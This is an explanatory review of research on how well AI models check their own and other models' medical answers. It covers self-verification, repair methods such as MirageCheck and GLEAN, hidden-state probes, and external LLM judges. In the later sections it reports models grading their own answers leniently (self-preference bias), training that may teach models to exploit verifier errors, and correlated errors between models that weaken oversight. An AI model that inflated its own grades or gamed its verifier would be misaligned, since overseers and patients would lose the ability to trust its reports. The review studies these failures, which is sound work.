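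Qwen3-VL-32B was the most accurate model, but on the questions it got wrong, an average of at least 87% of its attempts gave the same wrong answer. Asking it again would therefore rarely have exposed the error. The small models in VeriMap also tended to repeat their mistakes when they answered a second time. A model that gives the same wrong answer 20 times might still reject that answer when asked to judge it, so these figures aren't false acceptance rates. But they don't suggest that larger models are less confident in the errors they still make.

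### Evidence from frontier models

No published study appears to measure how well models, from small ones to the current frontier, verify their own medical answers. VeriMap includes only small models, and Lu and colleagues didn't use clinical questions.

The closest evidence on frontier models comes from Davidson and colleagues, who tested GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3 in three sizes each on stock prices, basketball scores and lottery numbers. The smaller versions were worse verifiers overall. They mostly kept the ability to confirm true statements but lost more of the ability to reject false ones. If the same happens with medical facts, a smaller version used as the verifier to save money would accept more false answers.

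The smallest GPT-5.4 model, Nano, often declined to answer questions on sparsely covered topics, which was sensible because it almost never knew the answers. It did not show the same caution when verifying answers to such questions.

The full-size GPT-5.4 verified much better than it answered. For basketball games from around 2013, it gave the right score half the time, but it accepted 80% of correct scores and rejected 88% of altered ones. Its 12% false acceptance rate is far below any in VeriMap, but the researchers, not GPT-5.4, produced the wrong scores.

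More reasoning didn't improve verification overall here either. It made the GPT-5.4 models more likely to accept both true and false statements, while the Gemini 3 models became more balanced between the two.

Researchers could test whether larger models catch more of their own medical errors by giving several sizes of one model family the same questions, then having each size judge its own wrong answers and those of the others. Such a study would need many questions because strong models make few errors. GPT-5.5 got only about 207 of MetaMedQA's 1,373 questions wrong. At that error rate, collecting 1,000 wrong answers would take more than 6,600 questions.

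## Can self-verification be repaired without a second model?

Current evidence suggests that self-verification can be only partly repaired without a second model. Researchers have reduced how often a model accepts its own wrong medical answers, but the best-tested method also makes it reject many more right ones. The largest improvement comes from giving the verifier clinical guidelines, which supply knowledge the model may lack. Small components that read a model's internal activity do very well on mathematics and trivia but less well on medical questions.

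### When a faulty check becomes feedback

Repairing self-verification matters most when a system acts on the verdicts automatically. Jin and colleagues tested this case by running their six small vision-language models through a self-correction loop of up to five turns. They used 200 questions for each combination of model and question set, or 6,000 in all.

With the loop, average accuracy fell from 41.20% to 38.58%. Depending on the question set, 66.9% to 96.0% of the initially wrong answers were still wrong when accepted, and the loop corrected only 1.5% to 5.9%. Those corrections alone would have raised accuracy by at most 3.5 percentage points. Since accuracy fell, the loop must also have made roughly 9% to 15% of the initially correct answers wrong.

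The wording of the feedback may explain some of this damage. The next turn's prompt includes the verdict but ends with a request for "a corrected answer", even if the verdict was "correct". This could lead a model to change a right answer, much as the frontier model in Felizzi and colleagues' experiment did when told to reconsider. GPT-4o's accuracy changed much less in Zhan and colleagues' text-only loop, which stopped as soon as the model reported no error.

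### How MirageCheck works

Jin and colleagues propose a repair called MirageCheck, which re-examines only the answers that the ordinary self-check accepted. Suppose a chest X-ray shows a shadow in the right lung, but the model, asked which lung contains the shadow, answers "the left lung" and then accepts that answer. MirageCheck takes the same model through three stages, called Contrast, Measure and Bind, using new conversations to control what the model sees.

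In Contrast, the model first answers the original question again without seeing its first answer. Suppose it now says "the right lung". It then sees both answers but not the X-ray, so it can't yet settle which is right, and it has to turn their disagreement into a neutral question. It might write, "On which side of the image is the shadow, and what does the side marker there say?"

In Measure, the model sees the X-ray and the neutral question but neither answer. It might report that the shadow is on the left side of the image, beside a marker reading "R". (By convention, a chest X-ray is displayed as if the viewer were facing the patient, so the patient's right lung is on the left of the image.) The system saves this observation and doesn't let the model revise it.

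Bind shows the model the saved observation and the two answers in random order. It hides the X-ray and doesn't reveal which answer came first. The model picks the answer that the observation supports, here "the right lung", and the system withdraws its acceptance of "the left lung". If the model had picked the left lung, the acceptance would have stood.

MirageCheck uses the model's second answer to help define the test but doesn't count it as a vote, which matters because a model asked again usually repeats its error. On PMC-VQA, MirageCheck lowered false acceptance to 40.3%, compared with 64.9% for a plain second attempt.

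### Fewer false acceptances, more false rejections

The strongest competing method was self-grounded verification, from Andrade and colleagues' work on multimodal judges. It asks the model to describe the relevant findings before seeing the proposed answer. The table compares averages over all six models and five question sets. The last three columns are calculated from the published rates, and the final one assumes that 41.2% of the answers are correct, as at the start of the loop.

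| Check | Wrong answers accepted | Balanced accuracy | Right answers rejected | Effect of acceptance on the odds of error | Wrong among accepted answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 50% | 0% | × 1 | 59% |
| Ordinary self-check | 72.9% | 55.5% | 16% | × 0.87 | 55% |
| Self-grounded verification | 58.9% | 57.8% | 26% | × 0.79 | 53% |
| MirageCheck | 39.5% | 61.2% | 38% | × 0.64 | 48% |

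MirageCheck accepts far fewer wrong answers than the ordinary check, but it also rejects more than twice as many right ones. The paper's abstract reports a 14.6-point reduction in false acceptance, while the main results report 19.4 points. The smaller figure matches the appendix's breakdown by model, where the rate falls from 59.4% to 44.8% and MirageCheck's balanced accuracy is 59.8%. MirageCheck beats its competitor on either set of figures.

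MirageCheck raised balanced accuracy on PMC-VQA from 56.4% to 64.2%. When Jin and colleagues instead withdrew the same number of acceptances at random, balanced accuracy fell to 55.3%, so greater strictness alone doesn't explain the improvement.

MirageCheck needs about nine model calls per answer, and it is less clear how much of its benefit comes from this extra computation. On two question sets, Jin and colleagues compared it with a majority vote over nine ordinary self-checks. The vote accepted 76.0% of wrong answers, while MirageCheck accepted 55.8%. But they ran the nine checks at temperature zero, which makes them nearly identical, so the vote had little chance of improving on a single check.

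MirageCheck did not improve balanced accuracy on MedXpertQA, the expert-level exam questions. False acceptance fell from 56.4% with self-grounded verification to 42.2%, but balanced accuracy also fell, from 52.5% to 51.8%, slightly below the ordinary check's 52.0%. At those rates, MirageCheck rejected about 54% of the right answers. This is probably because a model that can't interpret a difficult scan also can't supply a useful observation in the Measure stage.

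A balanced accuracy of 61% is too low for a system that releases answers without review. With generators as weak as these, nearly half of the accepted answers would be wrong. With a generator that is correct 80% of the time, about 14% of accepted answers would be wrong and more than 70% of rejected answers would be correct, so a clinician reviewing the rejections would spend most of the time on correct answers.

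The result was similar in the loop, where accuracy after five turns was 41.27% with MirageCheck as the verifier and 38.58% with the ordinary check. The share of initially wrong answers that were falsely accepted at least once fell from 87.7% to 42.7%. But the models had started at 41.20% accuracy, so the extra computation only kept the loop from lowering it. About half of the advantage over the ordinary check came from one model, Qwen3-VL. MedGemma gained almost nothing, and its false acceptances became more common on three of the five question sets.

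### Disagreement between repeated answers

A simpler approach is to ask the same question several times and treat disagreement as a warning. Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, measure disagreement by grouping answers with the same meaning. If p is the share of answers in each group, then:

entropy = −Σ p log p

Semantic entropy is zero when all the sampled answers have the same meaning, and it rises as they spread over more meanings. In one published example, a model asked for the target of the cancer drug sotorasib sometimes gives the right answer, KRAS G12C, and sometimes a wrong one, KRAS G12D. Repeated sampling can reveal this error because the answer changes from one sample to the next, but it would miss the error if the model had learned the wrong target and named it every time.

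In *Answer Disagreement Detects Unreliable Large Language Model Responses in Medical Question Answering*, Eryılmaz, Bahn and colleagues (2026) tested the idea on seven open-weight models, using a preregistered analysis plan. They sampled ten answers to each question and measured how well their entropy separated right answers from wrong ones. The measure, AUROC, is the chance that a randomly chosen right answer scores better than a randomly chosen wrong one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

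| Question set | AUROC | Accuracy gained by answering only the more confident half |
|---|---|---|
| LongHealth (long patient records) | 0.73 | 10.2 points |
| BioASQ (biomedical research) | 0.69 | 10.3 points |
| PubMedQA (research abstracts) | 0.58 | 4.9 points |
| MIMIC-IV-ED (emergency department decisions) | 0.56 | 4.3 points |

If the scores follow bell curves of equal width, an AUROC of 0.73 corresponds to a balanced accuracy of about 67% at the best threshold, and an AUROC of 0.56 corresponds to about 54%. MirageCheck's 61% falls between the two on this rough conversion, although the questions and models differ.

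The results also show that sampling is better at finding errors than at fixing them. Taking the most common of the ten answers raised accuracy by only 0.15 points. Prompting the models to verify their work in several passes lowered accuracy by 1.5 points on average.

Performance was worst where errors were most consistent. On LongHealth, the models agreed with themselves much less when they were wrong (0.77) than when they were right (0.94). On the emergency department decisions, agreement was 0.79 when they were wrong and 0.83 when they were right, so disagreement was a weak sign of error. Eryılmaz and colleagues point out that the confident, repeated errors that sampling misses are also the most clinically worrying. The same problem would limit sampling on medical images, where Byun and colleagues found that even a larger model mostly repeated its wrong answers.

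### Asking the question in reverse

Another method, *V-Loop* (Jin, Liao and Xia, 2026), checks an answer by asking the model a second question whose answer should follow if the first was right. In the paper's example, a scan shows a pneumothorax, or collapsed lung, and the model is asked where it is. The model answers "left upper lung", so V-Loop asks what abnormality is in the left upper lung. It accepts the first answer if the model says "pneumothorax" and treats any other reply as a sign of error.

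Some answers can't be reversed this way. If a model identifies an image as a CT scan, there is no second fact to ask about, so V-Loop rewords the original question and checks whether the answer stays the same. V-Loop also makes the model reuse its attention pattern over the image from the first answer. This is meant to base both answers on the same evidence, but it could also preserve a mistake if the model first attended to the wrong part of the image.

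On three open-weight models and three sets of medical images, V-Loop's AUROC ranged from 0.60 to 0.73 for open-ended questions. It was lower for most of the full question sets, which include yes-or-no questions, and for one model it was no better than chance (0.50). V-Loop usually beat the alternatives, including methods based on repeated sampling. Those methods drew only two samples per question, which gave disagreement little chance to appear, but one of them still did better than V-Loop on three of the six tests with InternVL3-8B.

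V-Loop and agreement checks seem to catch partly different errors. On one question set, adding V-Loop to a two-sample agreement check raised InternVL3-8B's AUROC for open-ended questions from 0.68 to 0.76. However, V-Loop does use a second model. DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp, a text model, writes the reverse questions and decides whether the answers match, although it never receives the image.

### Checking against clinical guidelines

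If a model misses its errors because it lacks knowledge, giving it that knowledge should help more than asking it again. GLEAN supplies the knowledge from clinical guidelines. Zhang, Seedat and colleagues tested it on AI agents that requested examinations and test results from real hospital records before making a diagnosis (*Guideline-Grounded Evidence Accumulation for High-Stakes Agent Verification*, 2026). The patients had diverticulitis, cholecystitis or pancreatitis, which are inflammations of the bowel, gallbladder and pancreas.

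GLEAN first retrieves guidelines relevant to the agent's diagnosis. The same model that made the diagnosis then judges whether each step of the work fits the guidelines. For each step i, GLEAN takes the probability s that the model gives to "yes" rather than "no", converts it to log-odds, and adds up the results:

evidence after step T = Σ 0.5^(T − i) × log[s / (1 − s)]

The factor of 0.5 halves a step's weight each time another step follows, because early steps are based on less information. A simple statistical model, fitted to 100 cases with known outcomes, converts the total into a probability that the diagnosis is right.

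With three guidelines per case, GLEAN's AUROC was 0.89 to 0.98 across the three diseases and two Qwen models, which had 7 billion and 30 billion parameters. A self-verification baseline, in which the model rechecked whether its diagnosis fitted the observations, scored 0.68 to 0.79. By the rough conversion above, balanced accuracy was about 81% to 93% for GLEAN and 63% to 72% for the baseline.

The guidelines account for much of the gain. In a version with one guideline per case, the 7-billion-parameter model scored 0.86 with the detailed text, 0.76 with a short abstract and 0.63 with an empty placeholder. This supports the missing-knowledge explanation more directly than the image experiments do. For uncertain cases, GLEAN can also compare the agent's work with guidelines for competing diagnoses, which raised the range of scores to 0.91–0.99. Like MirageCheck, this tests the answer against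 a specific alternative.

These results may not carry over to general use. Every patient had one of three well-documented abdominal conditions, so the test provides little evidence about rare diseases or cases that guidelines don't cover. A high AUROC also doesn't guarantee that accepted answers are safe. For pancreatitis, the smaller model's AUROC was 0.91 with three guidelines, but 36% of the diagnoses in the half that GLEAN ranked highest were wrong. Wrong diagnoses were probably more common for that disease, so even a good ranking left many near the top. Three clinicians who reviewed 50 cases rated GLEAN's overall usefulness at 4.67 out of 5, but the study didn't test whether it improved their decisions.

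### Reading a model's internal activity

The best argument against relying on an external judge comes from Gnosis, a small component described in *Can LLMs Predict Their Own Failures?* (Ghasemabadi and Niu, 2025). A model might approve its own wrong answer when asked, even though its internal activity while producing that answer differed from its activity when producing correct ones. Gnosis was trained to detect such differences.

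Gnosis estimates the probability that a language model's answer is correct, without changing the model. It uses the hidden states from the model's last layer, which are long lists of numbers that each represent a word or word fragment. It also uses the attention maps from all the model's layers, which record how strongly each part of the text draws on the others. Gnosis compresses both to a fixed size and bases its estimate on patterns across the whole response.

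Gnosis has about 5 million parameters and learns from answers labelled right or wrong. To produce these, Ghasemabadi and Niu had each language model answer about 14,000 mathematics problems and 40,000 trivia questions, then compared the answers with the known solutions. The whole process cost about $25 for the largest model they used, which has 20 billion parameters.

On competition mathematics, Gnosis reached an AUROC of 0.93 to 0.96 for three small Qwen3 models and 0.85 for OpenAI's gpt-oss-20B. It generally beat both specialised judges with 8 billion parameters and Gemini 2.5 Pro, a leading commercial model in 2025. Gemini did better in some cases, including gpt-oss-20B's mathematics answers (0.92) and the smallest Qwen3 model's trivia answers (0.90, compared with 0.87 for Gnosis). Gnosis took about 25 milliseconds per answer, while one of the specialised judges took about a second or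 more on long answers.

These results show that a model may contain usable signs of its errors even when its own verdicts are weak. But the comparison favours Gnosis, which, unlike Gemini, was trained on thousands of each model's successes and failures on similar questions. Gnosis may partly have learned which kinds of question a model tends to get wrong. Its AUROC was lower, at 0.74 to 0.82, on MMLU-Pro, a test of academic subjects that was not part of the training.

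### Tests of internal signals on medical questions

None of the main Gnosis experiments used a clinical benchmark, but other researchers have tested probes, which are simpler tools for reading hidden states, on medical exam questions. In *Prompt Embedding Probes (PEP)*, Mrykhin and Malykh (2026) had three Qwen3 models answer MedQA questions, then trained probes to predict which answers were wrong.

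| Model | AUROC, standard probe | AUROC, improved probe |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B | 0.51 | 0.52 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.70 | 0.73 |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.74 | 0.84 |

The signal was absent in the smallest model and fairly strong in the largest. An AUROC of 0.84 corresponds to a balanced accuracy of about 76%, well above MirageCheck's, though on material that is easier for a model to read. But these probes were trained on 8,000 MedQA questions with known answers. When Mrykhin and Malykh trained probes for Gemma 3 12B only on trivia and school mathematics, their AUROC on MedQA was 0.51 to 0.53. Gnosis, which is trained on a similar mixture, is a more elaborate reader and might transfer better, but apparently nobody has shown that it does for clinical answers.

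Probes can also lose accuracy on a different medical exam from the one they were trained on. In *Investigating Linear Probe Robustness to Linguistic Register, Medical Specialty, and Corpus Shifts*, Mishra, Abu-Hanna and Calixto (2026) trained probes on MedQA for four open-weight models with 2 to 8 billion parameters. Changing the medical specialty lowered AUROC by about 0.03, rewriting textbook questions in the style of patients or clinical notes lowered it by about 0.10, and switching to Indian entrance exam questions lowered it by 0.21. A hospital would therefore need to test a probe on its own questions, and probably retrain it.

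Reading hidden states may not be worth the trouble. In the same study, the probes did no better than the probability the model gave to "yes" when asked whether an answer was medically correct. The models judged answers supplied by the exam, so the result doesn't show whether either method catches a model's own errors. Outside medicine, Li, Ma and Wang (2026), in *Detecting Errors in Large Language Model Responses*, found that adding a model's hidden states to the combined signals from its output raised AUROC by only about 0.004 on one task and 0.039 on the other.

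Results on medical images are more encouraging. *MedProb* (Nourbakhsh, Yang and Rios, 2026) trained simple classifiers to pick the right option using a vision-language model's hidden states. Qwen3-VL-8B, one of the models in VeriMap, averaged 68.3% accuracy when it answered in words and 81.9% when the classifier chose for it. These models may therefore have some of the knowledge they seem to lack, but not use it when they answer. But the classifiers learned from up to 1,000 labelled questions, so they may also have picked up patterns in the question sets. The study also didn't test whether the classifiers could judge an answer the model had already given.

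Other methods need no labelled examples. *VIHD* (2026) hides the parts of an image that a medical model attended to most and uses the changes in its answers to detect errors. But a hospital can only use methods that read or alter a model's internal activity if it has access to that activity, which it can get by running an open-weight model on its own computers. If it uses a commercial model online, it usually sees only the output and must rely on the provider to build such a check.

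## Why is grading given to a separate and often stronger model?

Because self-checks miss so many errors, developers and researchers often use an external judge to grade answers. The judge is a separate model, may be stronger, and often has a reference, such as an answer key, a rubric (a list of grading criteria) or a source text. These three advantages help for different reasons, but many systems combine them, so it is hard to tell how much the choice of judge contributed.

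### A stronger model knows more of the answers

A judge without a reference answer should recognise more errors if it can answer more of the questions itself. On non-medical tasks, Lu and colleagues found that open-weight models that solved more problems also gave more accurate verdicts. When these models judged answers from other model families, they accepted slightly fewer wrong ones.

In *Do Before You Judge* (2025), judges first answered each question themselves and then used their own answer as the reference. This made them better at rejecting wrong answers when their own answer was right, but they tended to mark down correct answers when their own was wrong.

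A weak judge can also distort comparisons between models. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) graded models on multiple-choice questions by whether their answers matched a judge model's. The judges overrated models weaker than themselves, because both sometimes chose the same wrong option. They underrated stronger models, because they marked correct answers wrong on questions they had missed themselves.

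Evaluators can correct a judge's scores with human labels, but this saves little work if the judge is too weak. *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* (Plesner, Northcutt and colleagues, 2026) cites a proof that a judge no stronger than the system it grades can at best halve the number of human labels needed. This is a problem when grading the newest models, because few stronger judges are available.

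### A different model may not share the error

The small models in VeriMap accepted their own errors more readily than other models' errors, which is a reason to use a separate judge even if it is no stronger. Lu and colleagues found that filtering answers helped least when a model checked its own work and most when the judge came from a different model family. Access to an answer key can't explain the difference, because none of their judges had one.

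However, models from different companies often make the same mistakes. Kim and colleagues compared 71 models on 14,042 four-option questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong option 60% of the time on average, compared with the 33% expected from random choice among the wrong options. Accurate models shared more of their errors, even across companies. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) also reports that errors become more similar as models become more capable.

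Suppose a judge accepts an answer only if it would have chosen the same one, and it also misses half of the questions the generator missed. If the two choose the same wrong option 60% of the time when both are wrong, the judge accepts 30% of the generator's errors. If their wrong choices matched only at the chance rate, it would accept 17%. A stronger judge would miss fewer of these questions, but on those it did miss, it might choose the same wrong option as a strong generator more often. *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (2026) points out that agreement between two models doesn't reveal whether both are right or both have made the same mistake.

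### Comparable scores and lenient self-grading

Researchers who compare many models usually want one judge for all of them. *MedLoCoMo* (2026), a benchmark of long medical dialogues, uses a single Gemini 3 Flash judge for this reason. Judges can differ greatly in how harshly they grade. In *Scaling Clinical Judgment to Evaluate Medical AI*, Buckley, Kanjee and colleagues (2026) had three models score the same responses to diagnostic cases with the same rubric. The average score was 74% from Gemini 3.1 Pro, 59% from GPT-5 and 57% from Claude Opus 4.6. Subtracting a fixed amount for each judge wouldn't correct these differences, because Claude was the harshest of the three on one set of cases and the most lenient on another.

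If every model graded itself, these differences would affect the ranking. Ansari and colleagues tested eight models on clinical questions. Each model ranked all the answers and scored each one on five criteria, for a maximum of 25 points. The last column below is calculated from the published averages.

| Model | Average score from all eight judges | Score it gave itself |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 23.1 | 23.2 |
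| GPT-5.6 Terra | 21.7 | 18.4 |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 21.1 | 24.0 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 20.8 | 22.2 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 20.6 | 20.2 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 20.4 | 22.8 |
| Qwen 3.5 122B | 17.5 | 20.3 |
| Qwen 3.8 27B | 16.4 | 16.4 |

With self-grading, Gemini 3.7 Flash would have come first, and GPT-5.6 Terra would have fallen from second place to seventh. Terra still ranked its own answers above 94% of the competing ones, so it probably gave itself a low score because it grades all answers harshly. A developer could also raise a self-graded score by making the model a more lenient grader, without improving its answers.

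Using the same judge for every model prevents this, but that judge can still favour its own answers if it is also being tested. *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) reports that one small Gemma model overrated its own health answers by nearly 11 points, while Llama models showed no strong preference. Buckley and colleagues found no systematic self-preference in their three commercial judges.

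### Judges that are too costly to deploy

A judge only has to grade a test set, so it can be a model that would be too large, slow or expensive for everyday use. *MAM-AI* (Ren, 2026) describes an assistant for nurse-midwives in Zanzibar that runs offline on Android phones, using a model with about 4 billion parameters. Ren did most of the evaluation on a computing cluster, where the judge could be 30 times larger.

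To choose the judge, Ren tested five candidates on 6,853 cases in which physicians had decided whether an answer met a particular criterion. The physicians marked 77% of the criteria as met. OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss-120b came within 4 points of that rate, while the stronger GPT-5 was nearly 19 points too low. Ren chose gpt-oss-120b because its scores were closest to the physicians' and because he could run it himself, which made the grading free to repeat and easier to reproduce.

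This choice was sensible for estimating average quality, but it might be wrong for approving individual answers. GPT-5 gave credit for 18% of the criteria that physicians had marked as unmet, compared with 32% for gpt-oss-120b.

### How much of the benefit comes from the reference?

*The Anatomy of a Blind Spot* (2026) tested the same judge on 500 pairs, varying the information it received. Without any change of model, its balanced accuracy rose from 64.5% with no help to 85.2% with relevant background knowledge and 91.9% with the reference answer.

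A model can grade well without being separate or strong if it has a good reference answer. *Reference-Guided Verdict* (2024) found that older models such as GPT-3.5 could accurately judge answers to questions they had gotten wrong themselves when they were given the reference answer, and that they showed no significant self-preference. Byun and colleagues used a Qwen3 model with only 4 billion parameters to compare answers about medical images with the answer key, and it agreed with GPT-5 on 92.2% of 500 examples.

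HuatuoGPT-o1, a medical reasoning model from 2024, is a clear example of how much an answer key can help with checking answers. Chen and colleagues took difficult exam questions, removed the answer options and kept the correct answers as a key. GPT-4o wrote out its reasoning and an answer, and the same model then checked that answer against the key. If it rejected the answer, it tried again with a randomly chosen strategy, such as returning to an earlier step or exploring a new path. Chen and colleagues then trained Llama models with 8 and 70 billion parameters on the reasoning that eventually led to correct answers.

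At this stage, the same model generated and verified the answers, yet a manual check found that 96.5% of its verdicts were accurate. In the next stage, the newly trained models answered more questions and received a reward of 1 for a right answer and 0.1 for a wrong one. GPT-4o was now a separate judge, and 94.5% of its verdicts were accurate. Simple text matching, which misses synonyms, was accurate only 70.5% of the time in the earlier stage and 74.5% in the later one. A specially trained verifier with 8 billion parameters was more than 90% accurate, so comparing answers with a key doesn't require an especially strong model.

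References help less when a question has many good answers. *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot* also tested a judge on summaries of news articles. The judge wrongly flagged 31% of sound summaries when it had only the article, and 70% when it also had a human-written summary, probably because it treated legitimate differences from that summary as errors.

*Reassessing High-Performing LLMs on Polish Medical Exams* (2026) uses the large DeepSeek-V4-Pro as its judge because the answer key may not list every correct answer to an open-ended question, and recognizing the others takes extensive medical knowledge. *Judging Against the Reference* reports that common changes to the prompt didn't stop judges from ignoring references they disagreed with.

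### An outside judge that approves clinical notes

Besides scoring models, judges increasingly make decisions about individual documents. *Verification Turns Capability Gaps into Routing Decisions* (Fatehi, Ghaffari and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that drafts clinical notes from doctor-patient conversations. A Gemma 3 model with 4 billion parameters writes the draft on a local computer. Claude Sonnet 4.6 then checks the draft against the transcript for unsupported claims, omissions and facts in the wrong section. If the draft fails, the small model gets feedback and revises it. After three failed rounds, the system sends the case to GPT-4.1.

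On 250 synthetic conversations, the judge accepted 188 of the small model's notes, and the system escalated the other 62 to GPT-4.1. After escalation, the judge accepted 249 notes, compared with 246 when GPT-4.1 wrote all of them. The system avoided using GPT-4.1 for three quarters of the notes with no apparent loss of quality, at least as judged by Claude.

No clinician checked the accepted notes, and the judge would have accepted only 32% of the reference notes that came with the conversations, mostly because it rated them incomplete. When the small model revised its drafts, the judge's completeness scores almost always rose, but the wording usually moved further from the reference notes. Some revisions may therefore have met the judge's standards without making the notes more useful. However, the notes the judge accepted shared more wording with the reference notes than those it rejected,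 which is some independent evidence that it could separate better notes from worse ones.

The judge also had an easier task than a verifier of medical answers. It could check the transcript to see whether the doctor had mentioned a diagnosis, but it didn't have to decide whether the diagnosis was right. A smaller judge might therefore be good enough, and running one locally would keep the conversations on site. Fatehi and colleagues do not establish how weak a judge could be and still separate good notes from bad ones.

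### Training with a cheap judge

Plesner and colleagues make the best case that a judge need not be strong, at least for training. They trained Qwen3 models of three sizes on HealthBench, a set of health conversations with physician-written rubrics. A verifier marked which rubric criteria each answer met, and its verdicts determined the reward. The researchers repeated the training with up to 12 verifiers, then had Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.5 score the trained models.

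The table shows some of the results on a mixture of hard and ordinary questions. The second column gives how often the verifier agreed with the three scoring models about whether an answer met a criterion.

| Verifier used in training | Agreement | Score, 8B model | Score, 4B model | Score, 1.7B model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No extra training | – | 0.33 | 0.38 | 0.29 |
| Grok 4.20 | 78% | 0.46 | – | – |
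| Gemma 4 26B | 78% | 0.45 | 0.39 | 0.32 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 86% | 0.42 | 0.41 | 0.33 |
| gpt-oss-20B | 84% | 0.37 | 0.36 | 0.26 |
| LFM2 24B | 49% | 0.34 | 0.17 | 0.03 |
| Qwen3 8B | 76% | 0.11 | 0.13 | 0.11 |

As a verifier for the 8-billion-parameter model, the cheap Gemma 4 26B did almost as well as the more expensive Grok 4.20. It also did better than gpt-oss-20B, even though gpt-oss-20B agreed more often with the scoring models. Training with seven of the 11 verifiers tested made the 1.7-billion-parameter model worse. Most of these results come from single training runs, so small differences could be due to chance.

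The 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model did very badly when it graded itself, but it also harmed the two smaller models when it graded them, and the researchers couldn't determine why. Its poor result is therefore not strong evidence against self-grading in particular.

The scores come from language models, so any mistakes that the trained models and the three scoring models share would go unnoticed. The three agreed on 84% to 91% of criteria. Two human experts checked 50 of Claude's verdicts and found no errors, but a sample that small can't rule out an error rate of around 6%. Plesner and colleagues never used the three expensive models as verifiers during training, so the experiment doesn't show that cheap verifiers train models as well as expensive ones would.

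Even if training tolerates a verifier's errors, approving answers for patients may not. The training method has the model write eight answers to each question and learns from how they compare:

advantage = (reward − group average) / group standard deviation

Suppose three answers deserve scores of 0.3, 0.5 and 0.7, but a lenient verifier adds 0.2 to each. The advantages stay the same, so the leniency does no harm in training. But if a hospital releases every answer that scores at least 0.6, the second answer passes when it should fail.

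Random errors also tend to average out in training, where a run of 100 steps produces about 96,000 answers and roughly a million verdicts. A patient gets only one answer, and correct verdicts on other people's answers don't offset a mistake in that one. Systematic errors can cause trouble in training too, because a model may learn to exploit them. Plesner and colleagues did not run a dedicated test for this.

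### What external judges cost

Strong judges can be expensive. Plesner and colleagues estimated that grading 1,000 HealthBench tasks cost $133.20 with Claude Opus 4.6 and $0.45 with Gemma 4 26B. Either price is affordable for a single evaluation, but at the same rates, grading the 96,000 answers in one training run would cost about $12,800 with Claude and $43 with Gemma.

Requiring a judge to approve every answer adds a cost for every patient. In Fatehi and colleagues' system, judging accounted for 99% of the spending on outside models. The system cost an average of $0.20 per note, compared with $0.12 when GPT-4.1 wrote every note, because the small model's drafts needed more rounds of checking.

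Using an outside judge may also require sharing confidential information. Fatehi and colleagues' small model runs locally, but the transcripts leave the computer when Claude checks the notes. Buckley and colleagues couldn't send real emergency patients' case text to outside services, so they left those cases out of their self-preference test.

Their alternative is PrecepTron, a Qwen3 model with 32 billion parameters that a hospital can run on a single 80-gigabyte graphics processor. They trained it on physicians' scores for between 2 and 46 cases per task, which raised its agreement with physicians by 4 to 15 percentage points. On the diagnostic cases where the three commercial judges differed widely, PrecepTron agreed with physicians on 61% of responses, compared with 68% for Gemini, 30% for GPT-5 and 28% for Claude. A smaller judge trained on physicians' scores can agree with physicians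 more often than some much stronger models do, but it needs physicians' scores for each new task.

Relying on one company's judge creates further risks. *A Scoping Review of LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare and the MedJUDGE Framework* (2026) found that only 10 of 49 studies used judges from more than one model family, so one family's biases could affect many results. Unreliable outside services also prevented Plesner and colleagues from completing some of their training runs.

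Scores can also change when a company updates or withdraws a judge, even if the answers stay the same. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (2023) warned that absolute scores would probably shift more with a new judge than direct comparisons between answers would. An evaluator can regrade the old answers with the new judge to separate a change in the grading from a change in the generator. Running an open-weight judge, as Ren did, avoids the problem as long as the evaluator keeps the same version.

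## How reliable are the external judges?

External judges often agree with physicians about as well as physicians agree with each other, but they can still accept most of the errors they are supposed to catch. The most detailed audit so far implies that a judge accepted around 60% of wrong claims about heart disease, even though it could check them against clinical guidelines. Scores also depend heavily on the judge, and models from different companies can make the same mistakes.

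### An audit of cardiology answers

In *Mitigating Hallucinations in Medical Question Answering on ESC Cardiology Guidelines*, Masimov, Baghirli and Rashid (2026) tested a system that writes an answer, checks it against guidelines and corrects it. They used 160 questions covering four guidelines from the European Society of Cardiology. GPT-5.4 answered each question from memory in six or seven sentences. GPT-4.1-mini, a smaller and older OpenAI model, split the answer into separate claims and compared each general medical claim with five guideline passages. It decided whether the passages supported the claim, refuted it or left it open. GPT-5.4 then rewrote the refuted claims and GPT-4.1-mini checked again, for up to three rounds of correction.

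Masimov and colleagues ran the system three times with each of four search methods, which produced 1,920 final answers. GPT-4.1-mini refuted 606 claims on its first check. The researchers audited all 606 by hand, whereas many evaluations would have counted them all as errors.

| Result of the audit | Claims | Share |
|---|---|---|
| The claim contradicted the guideline | 284 | 47% |
| The claim agreed with the guideline, so the judge was wrong | 235 | 39% |
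| Another source supported the claim and the guideline didn't contradict it | 50 | 8% |
| The claim followed a different version of the guideline | 37 | 6% |

Fewer than half of the 606 refutations identified real errors. The 37 claims from other guideline versions could also be counted as errors, because outdated advice can mislead a doctor, but this raises the share only to 53%. Many of the refutations repeated the same claim across runs and search methods. Only 160 claims were distinct, and 59 of those (37%) were real errors.

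The audit may have overcounted the judge's mistakes. A practising internist reviewed the 62 distinct claims that the auditors had labelled as real errors and reclassified three, but the paper doesn't describe a similar review of the claims labelled as the judge's mistakes, so the expert's review could only lower the number of real errors. When GPT-5.4 later judged the same claims, it agreed with 113 of the 235 refutations that the auditors had labelled as GPT-4.1-mini's mistakes. But even if all 113 were real errors, more than a third of all GPT-4.1-mini's refutations would be unjustified.

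Unjustified refutations caused errors because GPT-5.4 rewrote the refuted claims. Rewriting fixed 38 of the 59 distinct errors, but it also introduced errors into 15 of the 75 correct claims that the judge had refuted. The final answers contained 49 real errors among the claims that GPT-4.1-mini refuted, and correction had introduced 17 of them (35%).

Masimov and colleagues report that only 32 of the 1,920 final answers (1.7%) contained a real error, and conclude that the system reduced errors roughly tenfold. But this figure covers only claims that the judge was still refuting at the end. It omits the errors that the judge accepted, which were probably much more numerous.

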